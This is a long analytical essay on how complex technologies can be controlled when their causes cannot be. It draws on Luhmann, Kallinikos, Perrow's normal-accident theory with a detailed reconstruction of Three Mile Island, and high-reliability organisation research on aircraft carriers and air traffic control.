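# Controlling technology without controlling causes: accidents, feedback and complex algorithmic systems

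## What would it mean to control a technology without controlling causes?

Engineers usually control a technology through its causes. They find the few conditions that produce a result, fix those conditions in advance and keep other influences out, so that the same input gives the same output, as in a kettle or a lathe. This method works less well when many processes run at once and act on one another, as they do in nuclear plants, stock markets full of trading programs, large computing services and neural networks (programs that adjust a very large number of internal values to fit examples, instead of following rules a programmer wrote). An engineer may know every part of such a system and still be unable to say which causes will produce its next result. Sociologists, safety engineers and cyberneticians (who study control and communication in machines and living things) have argued for decades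 about what control can mean in such systems.

In *Opacity and Complexity of Learning Black Boxes* (2021), the sociologist Elena Esposito asked how one can "control technology without claiming to control causes". She discussed the question in one paragraph of the text, which replies to colleagues' comments on an interview with her about algorithms. In her account, the question already underlay the 1980s debate on "high technologies". She named two books from that debate: *Normal Accidents* (1984) by the American sociologist Charles Perrow, and a slightly later one on the sociology of risk (1991) by the German systems theorist Niklas Luhmann. The English edition of Luhmann's book, *Risk* (2002), has a chapter titled "The Special Case of High Technology". Perrow had argued that some accidents arise from the way parts interact, without any one part being to blame. Given Luhmann's account of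 what technology is, such accidents are unsurprising. Esposito took from both men the problem of how to avoid damage when very many different processes run simultaneously. She applied it to neural networks, where processes run independently at many levels and the thing to control is the relation between them.

### Technology as a simplification that works

Luhmann was interested in how a technology becomes a dependable means to an end. Halfmann (1993), in *Technik und Kausalität*, quotes him on causality as an infinity that is open in both directions, since any event has endless preconditions and endless consequences. Building a device means selecting a few of these causal links, joining them so firmly that the effect always follows the cause, and shutting out the rest. Luhmann called the result a "functioning simplification".

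*The order of technology* (Kallinikos, 2005), an essay on information systems that draws heavily on Luhmann, divides the idea into functional simplification and functional closure. Simplification marks out a domain and rebuilds the complexity of the world inside it as a small set of causal relations. Closure puts a "protective cocoon" around those relations so that they run the same way each time. Neither is much use alone, because the chosen relations would be disturbed without protection, and closure can only keep things out if somebody has decided what belongs inside.

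The designers of a steam boiler select one causal chain from everything that goes on in the factory: fire heats water, the water turns to steam, the steam builds up pressure in a closed vessel, and the pressure drives an engine. Selecting that chain is the simplification. The shield includes the steel shell, which keeps the steam in and the weather out, but also the treatment that removes minerals from the feed water before they form scale on hot metal, the specification for the coal, the lock on the boiler-house door, and the training that teaches a stoker what to leave alone. Halfmann interprets containment just as broadly, including the housing of a nuclear reactor, the parts that protect electrical appliances from stray signals, and even the concentration with which someone using a memory technique keeps other memories away.

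Shielding lets engineers magnify the chosen causes far beyond anything they could risk in the open. Kallinikos gives the example of a motorway, where huge numbers of cars can travel fast because driving conditions are simplified and other interference is kept off the road. The same arrangement also means that a small disturbance on a busy motorway produces queues that take a long time to clear. A boiler failure is more serious, because a crack in the shell releases at once all the energy that the shell had allowed people to collect.

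### Why high technologies strained this view

The causes that designers exclude still exist outside the shield, and occasionally one gets in. A fixed chain of steps has no step for an event that its designers left out, so it cannot ignore the event or improvise around it, as a person might. Engineers therefore add safeguards such as a safety valve, a low-water alarm or a contingency plan. In Kallinikos's terms, they carefully reintroduce complexity as an annex to a system designed to remove it.

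However, the annex is also a functional simplification. The designers of a safety device guess in advance what might go wrong and give the device a fixed set of responses. A valve that can stick needs an inspector or a second valve, and those can fail too. Kallinikos describes the outcome as a scaffold, in which second-order technologies monitor the primary process and third-order technologies monitor the second-order ones. He remarks that scaffolds often collapse in one blow. Demetis points out in *Technology as an Observing System* that devices that regulate other devices are old. On his reading, Luhmann reserved the term "high technology" for cases that go beyond the limits of such technical regulation.

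Added devices can also affect the process and each other in unplanned ways. A pump that automatically refills a boiler when the water runs low is a good safeguard, but if the metal has already overheated, a rush of cold water can burst the vessel. According to Kallinikos, Luhmann sorted the resulting problems into three groups. Chaos effects start small and local and spread through the whole system. Interference effects are the unforeseen results of human intervention, such as pollution, and people can learn from them over time. One-off events are so particular that people learn very little from them.

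Luhmann rewrote a line of the poet Hölderlin to say that where there is control, risk grows as well. Rammert (2014), in *Unsicherheit trotz Sicherheitstechnik?* ("Insecurity in spite of safety technology?"), starts from a similar puzzle but is less pessimistic. He argues that safeguards need safeguards of their own, either more technology or more human involvement. More technology adds complexity. People can deal with situations that no designer foresaw, but they act irregularly and bring in uncertainties of their own. Rammert thinks safety can still improve on balance if people try out and adjust each arrangement where they use it, instead of optimising the whole as one uniform system. That seems the more defensible position. Safety valves presumably prevent many more explosions than they cause, and Kallinikos himself says only that control raises safety in some respects and lowers it in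 others. The net effect will depend on the case, and theory alone is not enough to determine it.

An engineer might object that nobody needs to control every cause, because it is enough to know the odds. Krohn and Krücken, in *Risiko als Konstruktion und Wirklichkeit*, trace the standard measure of risk, the expected size of a loss multiplied by its average probability, through the history of insurance. Accident insurance followed the steam engine and the railway in mid-nineteenth-century England. Accident insurers at first had very little data for classifying accidents, but insurers in general could estimate risks more reliably once they had sorted dangers into classes and observed enough cases. Krohn and Krücken argue that some risks of the later twentieth century can no longer be valued statistically in a way that society will accept. Kallinikos gives a technical reason for a similar conclusion.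 Estimating a probability requires data on a clearly bounded system, and if nobody can say where the system ends, it is hard to know what to count. Steam-age boilers were similar enough, and burst often enough, to provide such data, but a unique network that changes every week does not.

Kallinikos describes two developments that weaken the shielding of software, though he grants that software might look like the best-shielded technology, since a program accepts only certain inputs, follows fixed procedures, and is protected by passwords and encryption. The first development is that organisations use information systems to supervise other technologies, which concentrates many local risks in the supervising system. His example is a server for monitoring traffic control at Heathrow airport, which went down for a few hours in 2004. The second, which he thinks matters more, is interoperability,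 the ability of separate systems to exchange data and functions. Any two programs can in principle be made compatible, however laborious the job, whereas a railway and an airline can only meet at the airport station, where one takes over from the other, because their machinery cannot be merged. The internet's purpose is to connect things, which requires openings in the shield.

Kallinikos recognises that trouble does not spread freely everywhere, because firewalls, old incompatible systems and deliberate exclusions divide the internet. He calls it naïve to picture one smooth platform. His argument is conceptual and draws on a handful of incidents, without counting failures before and after systems were connected. It gives a good reason to expect closure to become harder to maintain, but does not establish how often closure fails.

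### Three ways for a cause to be out of reach

It is easy to run together several quite different complaints here, and they call for different remedies.

Sometimes the causes are hidden only from a particular observer. Esposito draws on the cybernetician Ross Ashby, who held that a black box, a system known only by its inputs and outputs, is always a black box *to somebody*. A company may keep its program secret, or the observer may lack the training to understand it. Esposito agrees with one of her commentators that some statistical methods that are now routine seemed opaque for a long time. Disclosure and education deal with this kind of obscurity, so it is no reason to stop trying to control causes.

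In other cases an expert with full access could find the causes, but there are too many to trace in time. An inquiry may take a year to work out what happened in a plant during the ten minutes its operators had to respond. In ordinary use, according to Halfmann, people cannot reconstruct the whole chain of past causes that is supposed to guarantee that a technology works, so they switch it on and hope. He calls their confidence an illusion of control, which lasts until damage occurs. He also warns against the usual verdict of individual error, which is only one of several causes to which an inquiry can attribute a breakdown. A slower process or an earlier warning helps in these cases because it gives operators more time.

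Sometimes interaction alone produces an effect, and no single part contains the cause. On a crowded motorway, one driver brakes lightly, the next brakes a little harder, and some way back the traffic stops even though nothing is blocking the road. A mechanic could take apart every car in the queue and find nothing wrong. *Mechanisms of Systematic Risk Production*, an essay on technology assessment, goes further, claiming that ecological and social systems, and in part technical ones, cannot be mapped in a causal model. That may be too strong, since modellers can reproduce such jams quite well with simple rules for how drivers follow one another, though they have to model the traffic rather than study each car separately. Esposito claims that the procedures of self-learning algorithms are impenetrable to any human observer, however competent, and not just because companies keep them secret.

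### Four kinds of control

If causes can be out of reach in these ways, "control" needs a wider meaning than the boiler's designers first gave it, one that covers at least four things.

- Control of causes is getting a result by isolating the factors that produce it and fixing them in advance. A baker weighs the flour, sets the oven and times the loaf.
- Control by effects, also called feedback, is observing what a system does and correcting it afterwards, without needing to know why it did it. Someone in a shower turns the tap until the water feels right and never thinks about the pipes.
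- Control by constraint is forbidding or blocking certain states of a system, whatever might lead to them. A gate at the top of the stairs stops the toddler who is chasing a ball and also the one who is just curious.
- Damage limitation is arranging a system so that a failure of any origin stays small or can be reversed. A traveller who carries her cash in two pockets loses only half of it to a thief, or to a hole in the lining.

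The boiler house uses all four kinds of control. The coal specification and the treated water control causes. The stoker corrects by effects when he watches the pressure gauge and damps the fire. He doesn't need to know whether the pressure rose because the coal is better or because the engine is drawing less steam. The safety valve constrains the pressure by opening above a set level, whatever caused the rise. A thick wall between the boiler and the workshop limits the damage if everything else fails.

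Feedback, constraints and damage limitation can each work without some knowledge of causes, but each has another requirement. Feedback requires a measurement that arrives before the harm. A constraint requires someone to specify the forbidden state in advance and have a way to detect or block it. Damage limitation requires a system whose parts can be separated, and connections between the parts tend to make that harder.

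Luhmann's point about safety devices implies that controlling a technology still requires controlling some causes. The valve works whatever caused the pressure, but only because its own spring and seat form a short, well-shielded causal chain, and the same is true of a gauge. The realistic version of Esposito's question is therefore whether people can use small parts whose causes they control to control a large system whose causes they don't, and whether those parts stay small and separate once they are connected to everything else.

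### Reliable is not the same as wanted

Esposito adds a problem that remains even when systems don't break. Drawing on two of her commentators, Wiebke Loosen and Armin Scholl, she distinguishes reliability, meaning that a system does what it was told, from validity or desirability, meaning that the result is one people want. In her view, algorithms are determined machines that do what is requested of them, but the result can be formally correct and still inadequate.

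It is unclear what it means for a program that learns to do "what it was told". Kallinikos argued in 2005 that neural networks do not really escape functional simplification, because the learning procedure is itself a standardised algorithm. If so, a network can follow that procedure exactly and still behave in ways that nobody specified. Its reliability in following the procedure is therefore little evidence that people will find its behaviour acceptable.

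Esposito's example is predictive policing, the use of software to forecast crime. She notes that the accuracy of these forecasts is highly doubtful, but cites an argument by the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt that even correct forecasts could make prevention worse. The people whom the software picks out may respond less to policing than others do, often because they have few alternatives. To use invented figures, if a patrol prevents 50 offences a year in the general population but only 10 after it moves to the profiled group, there will be 40 more offences a year, even though the forecasts are correct. The argument depends entirely on this difference in responsiveness, which has to be measured. If the profiled group responded more strongly than everyone else, the same move would reduce crime, so the argument is not a general proof against forecasting.

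The distinction matters especially for feedback, because feedback moves a system towards whatever somebody has chosen to measure. If a police force corrected its profiling software using the number of arrests among profiled people, that number could improve year after year while something was going wrong. The force would at least notice the problem if it tracked all offences, even if it didn't know why it was happening.

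## Why did Perrow think some accidents were inevitable?

Charles Perrow built his theory on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Trained operators spent more than two hours treating the wrong problem because a measurement they trusted no longer meant what it usually did. Perrow wrote a paper on the accident for the presidential commission that investigated it. He concluded that better training and equipment would make such accidents less common, but that certain kinds of system would keep having them however hard people tried to prevent them.

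### The accident at Three Mile Island

The plant's second reactor had two loops of water. The primary loop carried heat from the radioactive core to the secondary loop, where water turned to steam and drove a turbine. The primary loop was under enough pressure to keep its water from boiling. A tank called the pressuriser, which held water with steam above it, kept that pressure steady. A relief valve on top of the tank opened if the pressure rose too high.

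At about 4 a.m. a pump in the secondary loop shut off, and the main feedwater pumps and the turbine stopped with it. Backup pumps started as designed, but two closed valves blocked their water. Staff had closed the valves for a routine test two days earlier and had either forgotten to reopen them or closed them again by accident. The secondary loop could no longer remove enough heat, so the primary loop began to heat up. *Managing Nuclear Reactor Accidents* (Hamilton, 1980) gives the following times and pressures, in pounds per square inch (psi; a car tyre holds about 32).

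- After 4 seconds, the primary pressure had reached 2,255 psi and the relief valve opened.
- After 9 seconds, at 2,355 psi, the reactor shut itself down. The fuel continued to give off heat through radioactive decay.
- After 13 seconds, the pressure had fallen to 2,205 psi and the relief valve should have closed. It stuck open, and cooling water began to escape.
- After 2 minutes, at 1,640 psi, emergency pumps came on automatically and forced cold water into the reactor.
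- After 4 minutes 40 seconds, at 1,400 psi, the operators turned off one emergency pump and throttled the other.
- Between 1 hour 13 minutes and 1 hour 41 minutes, they shut down all four main coolant pumps, which were vibrating, to save them from damage.
- After 2 hours 18 minutes, an operator discovered the leak and stopped it by closing a second valve in the same line.

The operators did not get a main coolant pump running again until about 8 p.m. Perrow later wrote that more than half of the core melted.

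Throttling the emergency water did most of the harm. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the operators cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, and that the core would have escaped damage, even with the relief valve open, if they had left the pumps alone. They had no gauge for the water in the core, so they inferred it from the level in the pressuriser, which was rising. A rising level usually means that the loop is filling up. That morning, however, falling pressure let water boil elsewhere in the loop, and as pockets of steam formed there, water moved up into the pressuriser on its way to the open valve. The gauge therefore showed plenty of water while the core was losing it. The operators' training had also stressed the danger of "going solid", which means letting the pressuriser fill completely and lose its cushion of steam, so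 they turned down the supply when it seemed about to overfill.

The control room had a light for the relief valve, added after the valve failed once before, but it showed only that the control system had sent the valve a signal to close. The operators were trying to control the reactor by observing its effects, and the light didn't show whether the valve had actually closed. Other evidence was available but easy to dismiss. The valve had leaked for weeks, so readings from its drain pipe were already unreliable. More than 100 alarms went off early on, and the printer that recorded them fell over an hour and a half behind. About ten hours into the accident, hydrogen from the damaged core exploded inside the containment building and the pressure gauge jumped by 28 psi. One operator recalled that they had blamed a faulty instrument, which was a reasonable guess because several instruments were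 faulty.

Damage limitation worked better than feedback. The Commission estimated that 13 to 17 curies (a unit of radioactivity) of radioactive iodine escaped, while 7.5 million stayed in the primary loop and 10.6 million in the water of the containment building. A thick building holds in radioactive material whether or not anyone has diagnosed the leak. Containment was imperfect, though, because the building was set to seal automatically when pressure rose by 4 psi, and the early rise was only about 2. Before the building sealed, automatic pumps moved radioactive water into a neighbouring building, where it overflowed.

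### One fault and careless operators?

Two months after the accident, Babcock & Wilcox, which built the reactor, told a press conference that one valve had failed, that the plant had the means to cope, and that the real cause was that the operators had not followed correct procedures. Perrow (1981), in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, said the company was treating the accident as "discrete", meaning that one identifiable thing had gone wrong and someone could fix it. He noted that owners and manufacturers prefer this label because it lets them keep the system.

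He replied that several pieces of equipment had failed and that the control room was badly designed. He also argued that the operators had done what some of the company's own experts would have advised. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. That reactor was running at only 9 per cent of its power, and they found the fault in about 20 minutes, so there was no serious damage. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer then urged the company to tell every plant to leave the pumps on. The company had not yet acted on his proposal when the Three Mile Island accident happened, partly because colleagues feared that it would make pressurisers fill completely with water. The company sent out the new instruction after the accident, but within months it proved dangerous at another plant, and the company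 revised it back towards the old one.

Different action by the operators would have saved the core, as the manufacturer said, but so would a valve that closed, a light that showed the valve's true position, or a memo that reached the control room. Singling out the operators' action as *the* cause is the habit Halfmann warned against. It is more useful to ask whether competent people with those instruments and that training should have known better, and on this Perrow has the stronger case. Even the Commission, which criticised the operators' decisions, found that deficient training had left them unprepared.

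Perrow is less convincing when he says that nobody could have anticipated the accident. More than a year earlier, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public electricity company, had described nearly the same sequence of events, in which the pressuriser level rose while the pressure fell. The Commission also pointed to WASH-1400, an official risk study from 1974. The study's estimates implied that an accident like this one should have been expected within the 400 or so reactor-years that American plants had already run.

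Perrow answered that utilities sent the regulator about 2,000 reports of significant events every year, and the important one stood out only after the accident. That explains well why nobody acted, but it shows only that the operators didn't foresee the accident, which is a weaker claim than that nobody could have foreseen it.

### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

Perrow's explanation of why these trivial failures added up to a ruined reactor rests on two properties of systems.

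Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or quickly understand. In the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, Perrow gives the example of the *Dauntless Colocotronis*, an oil tanker that grazed a sunken wreck in the Mississippi. The gash happened to be where an oil tank adjoined the pump room, and oil seeped in. The oil thinned in the heat and leaked past a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated into an explosive gas and caught fire. The crew sprayed the fire with water, which spread the oil. Nobody had designed a link between the cargo and the engine, but the oil could reach the engine room because they were close together.

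Closeness is one of eight warning signs in *Accidents, Normal* (2001), Perrow's encyclopedia article on his theory. The others are shared connections, through which one failure can disable several parts; subsystems that depend on one another; few possible substitutes; feedback loops; controls that affect one another; instruments that measure things indirectly, such as the pressuriser gauge at Three Mile Island; and a limited understanding of the process. Where these features are absent, interactions are mostly what Perrow calls "linear", meaning that they follow the expected sequence or are at least plain to see. For example, a crane operator whose load is about to fall on a boiler has a serious problem but can see what is happening.

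A process is tightly coupled when it has so little slack that a disturbance spreads before anyone can intervene. The process cannot be delayed, its steps have to come in a fixed order, and there is only one way to reach the result. It has little spare material, equipment or staff, and any buffers or substitutes have to be designed in, since people are unlikely to find them on the spot. The time to intervene can be very short. Perrow noted that the steam generators in Babcock & Wilcox's design could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 minutes in two other firms' designs.

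Perrow combined the two properties in a chart with four quadrants.

- A dam is linear and tightly coupled. Engineers can easily understand how it fails, but nobody can call the water back.
- A nuclear plant is complex and tightly coupled, so failures can combine in baffling ways and leave little time to work them out.
- An assembly line is linear and loosely coupled. A fault in the middle doesn't interact in surprising ways with one near the end, and the workers can stop the line.
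- A university is complex and loosely coupled. One department's decision can have odd effects on another, but a colleague can cover for an absent teacher and a dean can withdraw a mistaken decision.

Perrow expected normal accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, such as nuclear plants. If a system is complex but loosely coupled, people have time to work out what has gone wrong. Failures in a simple but tightly coupled system, such as a dam, can be deadly, but the people in charge at least understand the problem they face.

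Perrow placed systems on the chart by judgement and didn't claim sharp boundaries. He put marine transport in the linear half, although his tanker story is a striking case of complex interaction. This was consistent with his view that linear systems occasionally have complex interactions and that even the most complex systems have mostly linear interactions. The two kinds of system differ in degree, and a handful of unplanned links may be enough to start an accident.

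Systems can also change position. In Perrow's account, rules on separation and narrow routes loosened the coupling of air traffic control, and the jet engine has simpler interactions than the piston engine it replaced. He thought most systems that began as complex and tightly coupled had since become less so. He therefore meant that some accidents are inevitable for as long as a system keeps its present design.

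### Why one organisation struggles with both

Perrow thought that even a good organisation could not be relied on to catch every surprise in time, because complexity and tight coupling make opposite demands on it.

1. In a complex system, small failures sometimes combine in ways that no designer or procedure anticipated.
2. Only people who work close to the equipment can make sense of such a combination, so they need the freedom to depart from the rules.
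3. In a tightly coupled system, trouble spreads fast and only the top of the organisation sees the whole, so operators need to carry out central orders or rehearsed procedures at once.
4. One organisation cannot fully give its operators that freedom and also demand that obedience.
5. An organisation that runs a complex and tightly coupled system will therefore sometimes respond to trouble in the wrong way.

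Three Mile Island supports part of this argument. The operators followed a central rule, to keep the pressuriser from filling, in a situation where it was wrong. Leaving the pumps running would have saved the core, but a rule to do so caused trouble at the next plant that relied on it. No rule seems to suit every case, and operators have to choose what to do before they know which case they are in.

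The accident fits the second premise less well. The people closest to the equipment failed for over two hours to understand what was happening, and the plant's managers and engineers struggled too. By Perrow's own account, the insight that saved the rest of the core came from someone who had just arrived. That person had no more direct experience of those two hours than a distant manager, but hadn't spent them getting used to a wrong explanation. Local discretion may matter less here than having someone look at the evidence afresh.

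Perrow's argument depends most on the fourth premise, but he was cautious about it, writing in 2001 that such a combination was difficult and "perhaps impossible". An organisation could try to switch between the two modes, with strict procedures for familiar emergencies and free judgement for strange ones. To do that, it has to recognise which emergencies are strange. The emergency at Three Mile Island looked familiar, so staff with a plan for switching might never have used it. Researchers who study unusually reliable organisations nevertheless think that some of these organisations manage both.

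### When a safeguard adds to the danger

Like Luhmann, Perrow thought that added safeguards could create new risks. A safeguard may be worse than none if it gives false reassurance, as the relief-valve light did. Before the plant had the light, operators could not easily tell whether the valve was open, and they presumably knew that. Once it had the light, they wrongly thought they could tell.

A false warning of missile attack shows another way for this to happen. The American air-defence command continually sent a test message to its command posts to confirm that the channels worked. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with a zero in the space for the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip changed the zero to a 2, and bomber crews started their engines. The function that checked the warning system had produced the false warning. Yet officers knew within minutes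 that the alarm was false, because neither the satellites nor the radar had detected any missiles. This second line of defence was valuable because it had so little in common with the first.

Backups lose much of their value when they share a weakness. Suppose each of two pumps fails on 1 in 1,000 occasions. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail on 1 in 1,000,000 occasions. But if a shared cause, such as a flood or a wrongly closed valve, disables both on 1 in 10,000 occasions, they fail together about a hundred times as often as a designer who assumed independence would calculate. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. Perrow quotes E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who thought that such failures came from adding complexity to designs, often in an attempt to prevent common-mode failures.

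Even so, the second pump is worth having, since one pump alone would fail about ten times as often. Perrow's cases show that extra equipment can cause accidents, but not how often it does, because he collected them from accidents, and accident reports rarely mention backups that worked.

### What "normal" means

Perrow called these accidents "normal" because the possibility of them is inherent in the system, not because they are common, as many readers assume. "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once," he wrote. He seems to have changed his mind about how often they happen. In 1981 he called them infrequent "but far from rare", while in the book he called them uncommon, even rare.

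An "inevitable" accident may still be very unlikely during the years a technology is in use. Suppose that a reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a normal accident in any year, and that the years are independent. For 100 reactors over 40 years (4,000 reactor-years), the chance of at least one accident is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^4000, or about 33 per cent. If the yearly chance were 1 in 10 million, the result would be about 0.04 per cent. Given unlimited time, an accident is certain in both cases, but a government deciding whether to build the reactors would regard them very differently. Perrow's argument from complexity and coupling gives a reason to think that the chance is above zero, but doesn't show how large it is. He wanted society to abandon or redesign some technologies because of how terrible their accidents could be, as well as because he expected accidents to happen.

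A normal accident doesn't have to be a catastrophe. After a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly. None was, because a catastrophe also requires conditions such as the wrong wind and a crowded neighbourhood that gets no warning.

Perrow distinguished normal accidents, which he also called system accidents, from component failure accidents, which he thought were far more common and in principle preventable. Both kinds can involve many failures, but in a component failure accident these follow a sequence that engineers can predict and understand, as when a dam collapses and destroys other structures. In a system accident, the failures interact in a way that nobody expected, and for a critical period nobody can follow what is happening.

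This distinction depends partly on what an analyst counts as a part. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, an essay on an aviation example, observes that the interface between two parts can also count as a part. The relief-valve light could then be classed as a faulty component or as a bad interaction between a working valve and a working lamp. An engineer who classed every interface as a component would find far fewer system accidents in the same records.

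### Chernobyl, Fukushima and the theory's predictions

In 1981 Perrow wrote that at least sixteen serious accidents or near accidents had preceded Three Mile Island in the United States, and that about sixteen more would follow within five years, or one for every 25 reactor-years. This forecast is hard to check because the count depends on what qualifies as a near accident, and he didn't say how many of the predicted sixteen would be *normal* accidents. In 1984 he expected a major nuclear disaster within a decade.

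Perrow wrote in 2001 that the 1986 explosion of the Chernobyl reactor in the Soviet Union was not truly a system accident, and neither were Bhopal, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* or the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. He reasoned that designers, managers and workers had made large mistakes and could have avoided all four accidents. To many people, though, Chernobyl had looked like confirmation of his theory, and MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000), an article on the new edition of his book, said that the four accidents had borne out his warnings perfectly.

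He reached the same conclusion about Fukushima, the Japanese plant where reactors melted down after an earthquake and tsunami in 2011. Perrow (2012) wrote in *Getting to Catastrophe* that in a normal accident everyone tries very hard to play safe, but an unexpected interaction causes the accident anyway. But the company operating Fukushima later admitted that it had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis, evaded regulations and trained its workers poorly. Perrow thought complexity and coupling had aided the disaster but had not caused it.

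Perrow correctly expected a nuclear disaster, and two happened, but by his own account neither came about in the way his theory described. It was honest of him not to claim these famous disasters as evidence, but this left his theory with less support than its reputation suggests. Apart from Three Mile Island, the nuclear accidents that he did count as system accidents were close calls.

If a normal accident requires everyone to have tried very hard to prevent accidents, as in Perrow's 2012 definition, then Three Mile Island doesn't qualify, even though it inspired the theory. He reported in 1981 that the plant was running with three backup feedwater pumps out of service, in violation of federal rules, and he wrote in 2001 that people at every level of the company did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. Perrow could reply that the accident would have happened sooner or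 later in a well-run plant too. That may be true, but we can't confirm it from what happened at Three Mile Island.

The test of ignored warnings has a similar problem. In 1981 Perrow argued that after an accident, investigators will always find something that can pass for an ignored warning. If he was right, almost any accident could stop counting as "normal" after a thorough inquiry. The fairest way to keep the distinction is to ask who knew what. Fukushima's managers received a specific warning and chose to disregard it, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island never saw the memo that described their situation. But the regulator and the manufacturer did see it, so whether "the system" had been warned depends on how much of the industry it includes.

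Evidence can hardly count against a theory in this form. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out that no accident-free record, however long, rules out a normal accident in the future. A disaster doesn't support the theory either if the inquiry finds negligence. Perrow did sometimes revise his views in response to events. When date-handling faults caused computer failures in the year 2000, the failures stayed isolated, and he concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought. But he reached this conclusion only after the date had passed, and a measure of coupling is most useful beforehand.

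Engineers can assess a system in advance, even though they can't classify an accident until it happens. They can list the shared pipes and indirect gauges in a plant, and work out how long its operators would have before a steam generator boiled dry. If Perrow was right, plants that score badly on both dimensions should have more accidents than equally well-managed plants that score better. Researchers can test this by comparing accident rates across many plants, without deciding whether any particular disaster was a normal accident. Designers can also act on the assessment by separating the pipes, installing a direct gauge or building a steam generator that holds more water.

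## Can well-run organisations prevent such accidents?

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, of the University of California, Berkeley, began to study what they called high reliability organisations, which did complicated and dangerous work every day with very few serious accidents. Their main cases were American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a Californian electricity grid. They observed ordinary working days, whereas Perrow had relied heavily on accident reports. In *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project*, Bourrier credits this kind of fieldwork with reviving research on risky organisations.

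### What the researchers saw

Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, described aircraft carriers, which seemed very likely to have accidents. Jets land at short intervals on a moving deck, close to fuelled aircraft and live bombs. Many of the sailors are about 20 years old, and almost the whole crew changes about every forty months. Nobody on board knows every task, and no manual explains how the tasks fit together.

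The routine for landing a jet shows how the crews cope. The jet catches a cable with a hook on its tail, and four engines below deck absorb the pull. The crew must set each engine for the weight and speed of the incoming aircraft. If the setting is too heavy, the cable can tear the hook out, and if it is too light, the aircraft can roll off the end of the deck. Separate teams set the engines by hand in different compartments, so one team's slip cannot affect all four. A mistake in the tower could make all four settings wrong, so the Navy adds further checks. Up to a dozen people around the ship listen to the settings over the communications network, and two stations repeat them. Experienced listeners pay little attention to the words until something doesn't fit the routine they expect.

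By April 1987 aircraft had made 250,000 of these landings on the USS *Enterprise*, requiring about a million settings, with no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong setting. Senior crew members estimated that the whole fleet had made six or seven serious errors in 20 years. The researchers put the rate at about one per million settings. This is impressive, but the estimate rests largely on memory. Crews did not document wrong settings that someone corrected in time, although those records would have shown how often the checks caught mistakes.

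Training never stops on a carrier, because new people keep arriving. A typical lieutenant commander is learning his present job while teaching his juniors and preparing for his next post. Rochlin and colleagues thought that this turnover, though it looks like a weakness, helped to keep the ships safe. Newcomers question old habits and veterans defend them, so people keep re-examining procedures that a settled crew might follow without thinking. When one carrier's preparation was cut by two weeks to save money, it had to finish training in the middle of a demanding exercise, and the researchers saw that the risks to people and equipment were higher.

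Air traffic control achieves its safety record with more stable staff and wider margins than an aircraft carrier has. Its rules keep aircraft miles apart, whereas a carrier works close to its limits. In a 1991 article, La Porte and Paula Consolini reported that as traffic grew, colleagues gathered behind the controller with the busiest screen, watched for trouble and offered advice, whatever their formal rank.

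The organisational psychologist Karl Weick joined this research, and he and Kathleen Sutcliffe later turned it into advice for managers. Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* lists their five maxims: notice weak signals of trouble, avoid extreme simplification, stay close to operations, maintain the ability to recover, and defer to expertise. The first depends on staff who report small errors and near misses, and on managers who want to hear about them. It is sensible advice, but a manager can follow it and still not know which signal matters, which was the difficulty with the warnings before Three Mile Island.

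### Local freedom under central discipline

Perrow had argued that no organisation can both give its operators full freedom to improvise and demand instant obedience. On the carriers, the researchers saw both. The Navy has a steep hierarchy, yet even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck must stop flight operations if he sees a danger, without asking anyone first. His superiors may criticise his judgement later, but they do not punish him for being wrong, and they often congratulate him in public if he is right. One senior officer described the different ways of working as overlays that the crew adds to the formal organisation as the task requires.

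Weick explained how obedience and discretion could coexist. An organisation first trains its people so thoroughly that they share the same assumptions and priorities, and can then trust them to decide alone. A sailor who stops a landing acts on his own authority, but years of central instruction have shaped what he regards as a danger. This weakens Perrow's premise considerably, because obedience and discretion don't have to compete during an emergency if most of the obedience comes earlier, in training.

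*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) identifies a limit to this solution. The sailor can stop a landing but cannot order one, and stopping is nearly always safe because there is little other traffic near a carrier at sea. At a crowded airport, breaking off a landing can be dangerous. Pilots who did so have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway, a conflict that neither the pilot nor a single controller may be able to foresee. Letting people decide on the spot works well where everyone knows which action is safe. The operators at Three Mile Island had no such action available, or at least did not know of one, and they caused damage while trying to be careful.

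People can stop questioning their superiors even in an organisation designed to let them do so. In 2001 the American submarine *Greeneville* surfaced into a Japanese training ship and killed nine people. According to APSF (2003), a newsletter on patient safety in anaesthesia, the boat's culture of reliability had broken down within hours, and a sonar operator and a control technician had failed to question their commander's actions, although their jobs required them to.

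### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose American nuclear weapons because they looked like a hard case for Perrow's theory. No weapon had detonated by accident, and the armed forces had much of what the Berkeley group thought an organisation needed, including strict discipline, constant training and money for backups. If Sagan found serious near-accidents even there, a clean record would be weaker evidence that an organisation had the danger under control.

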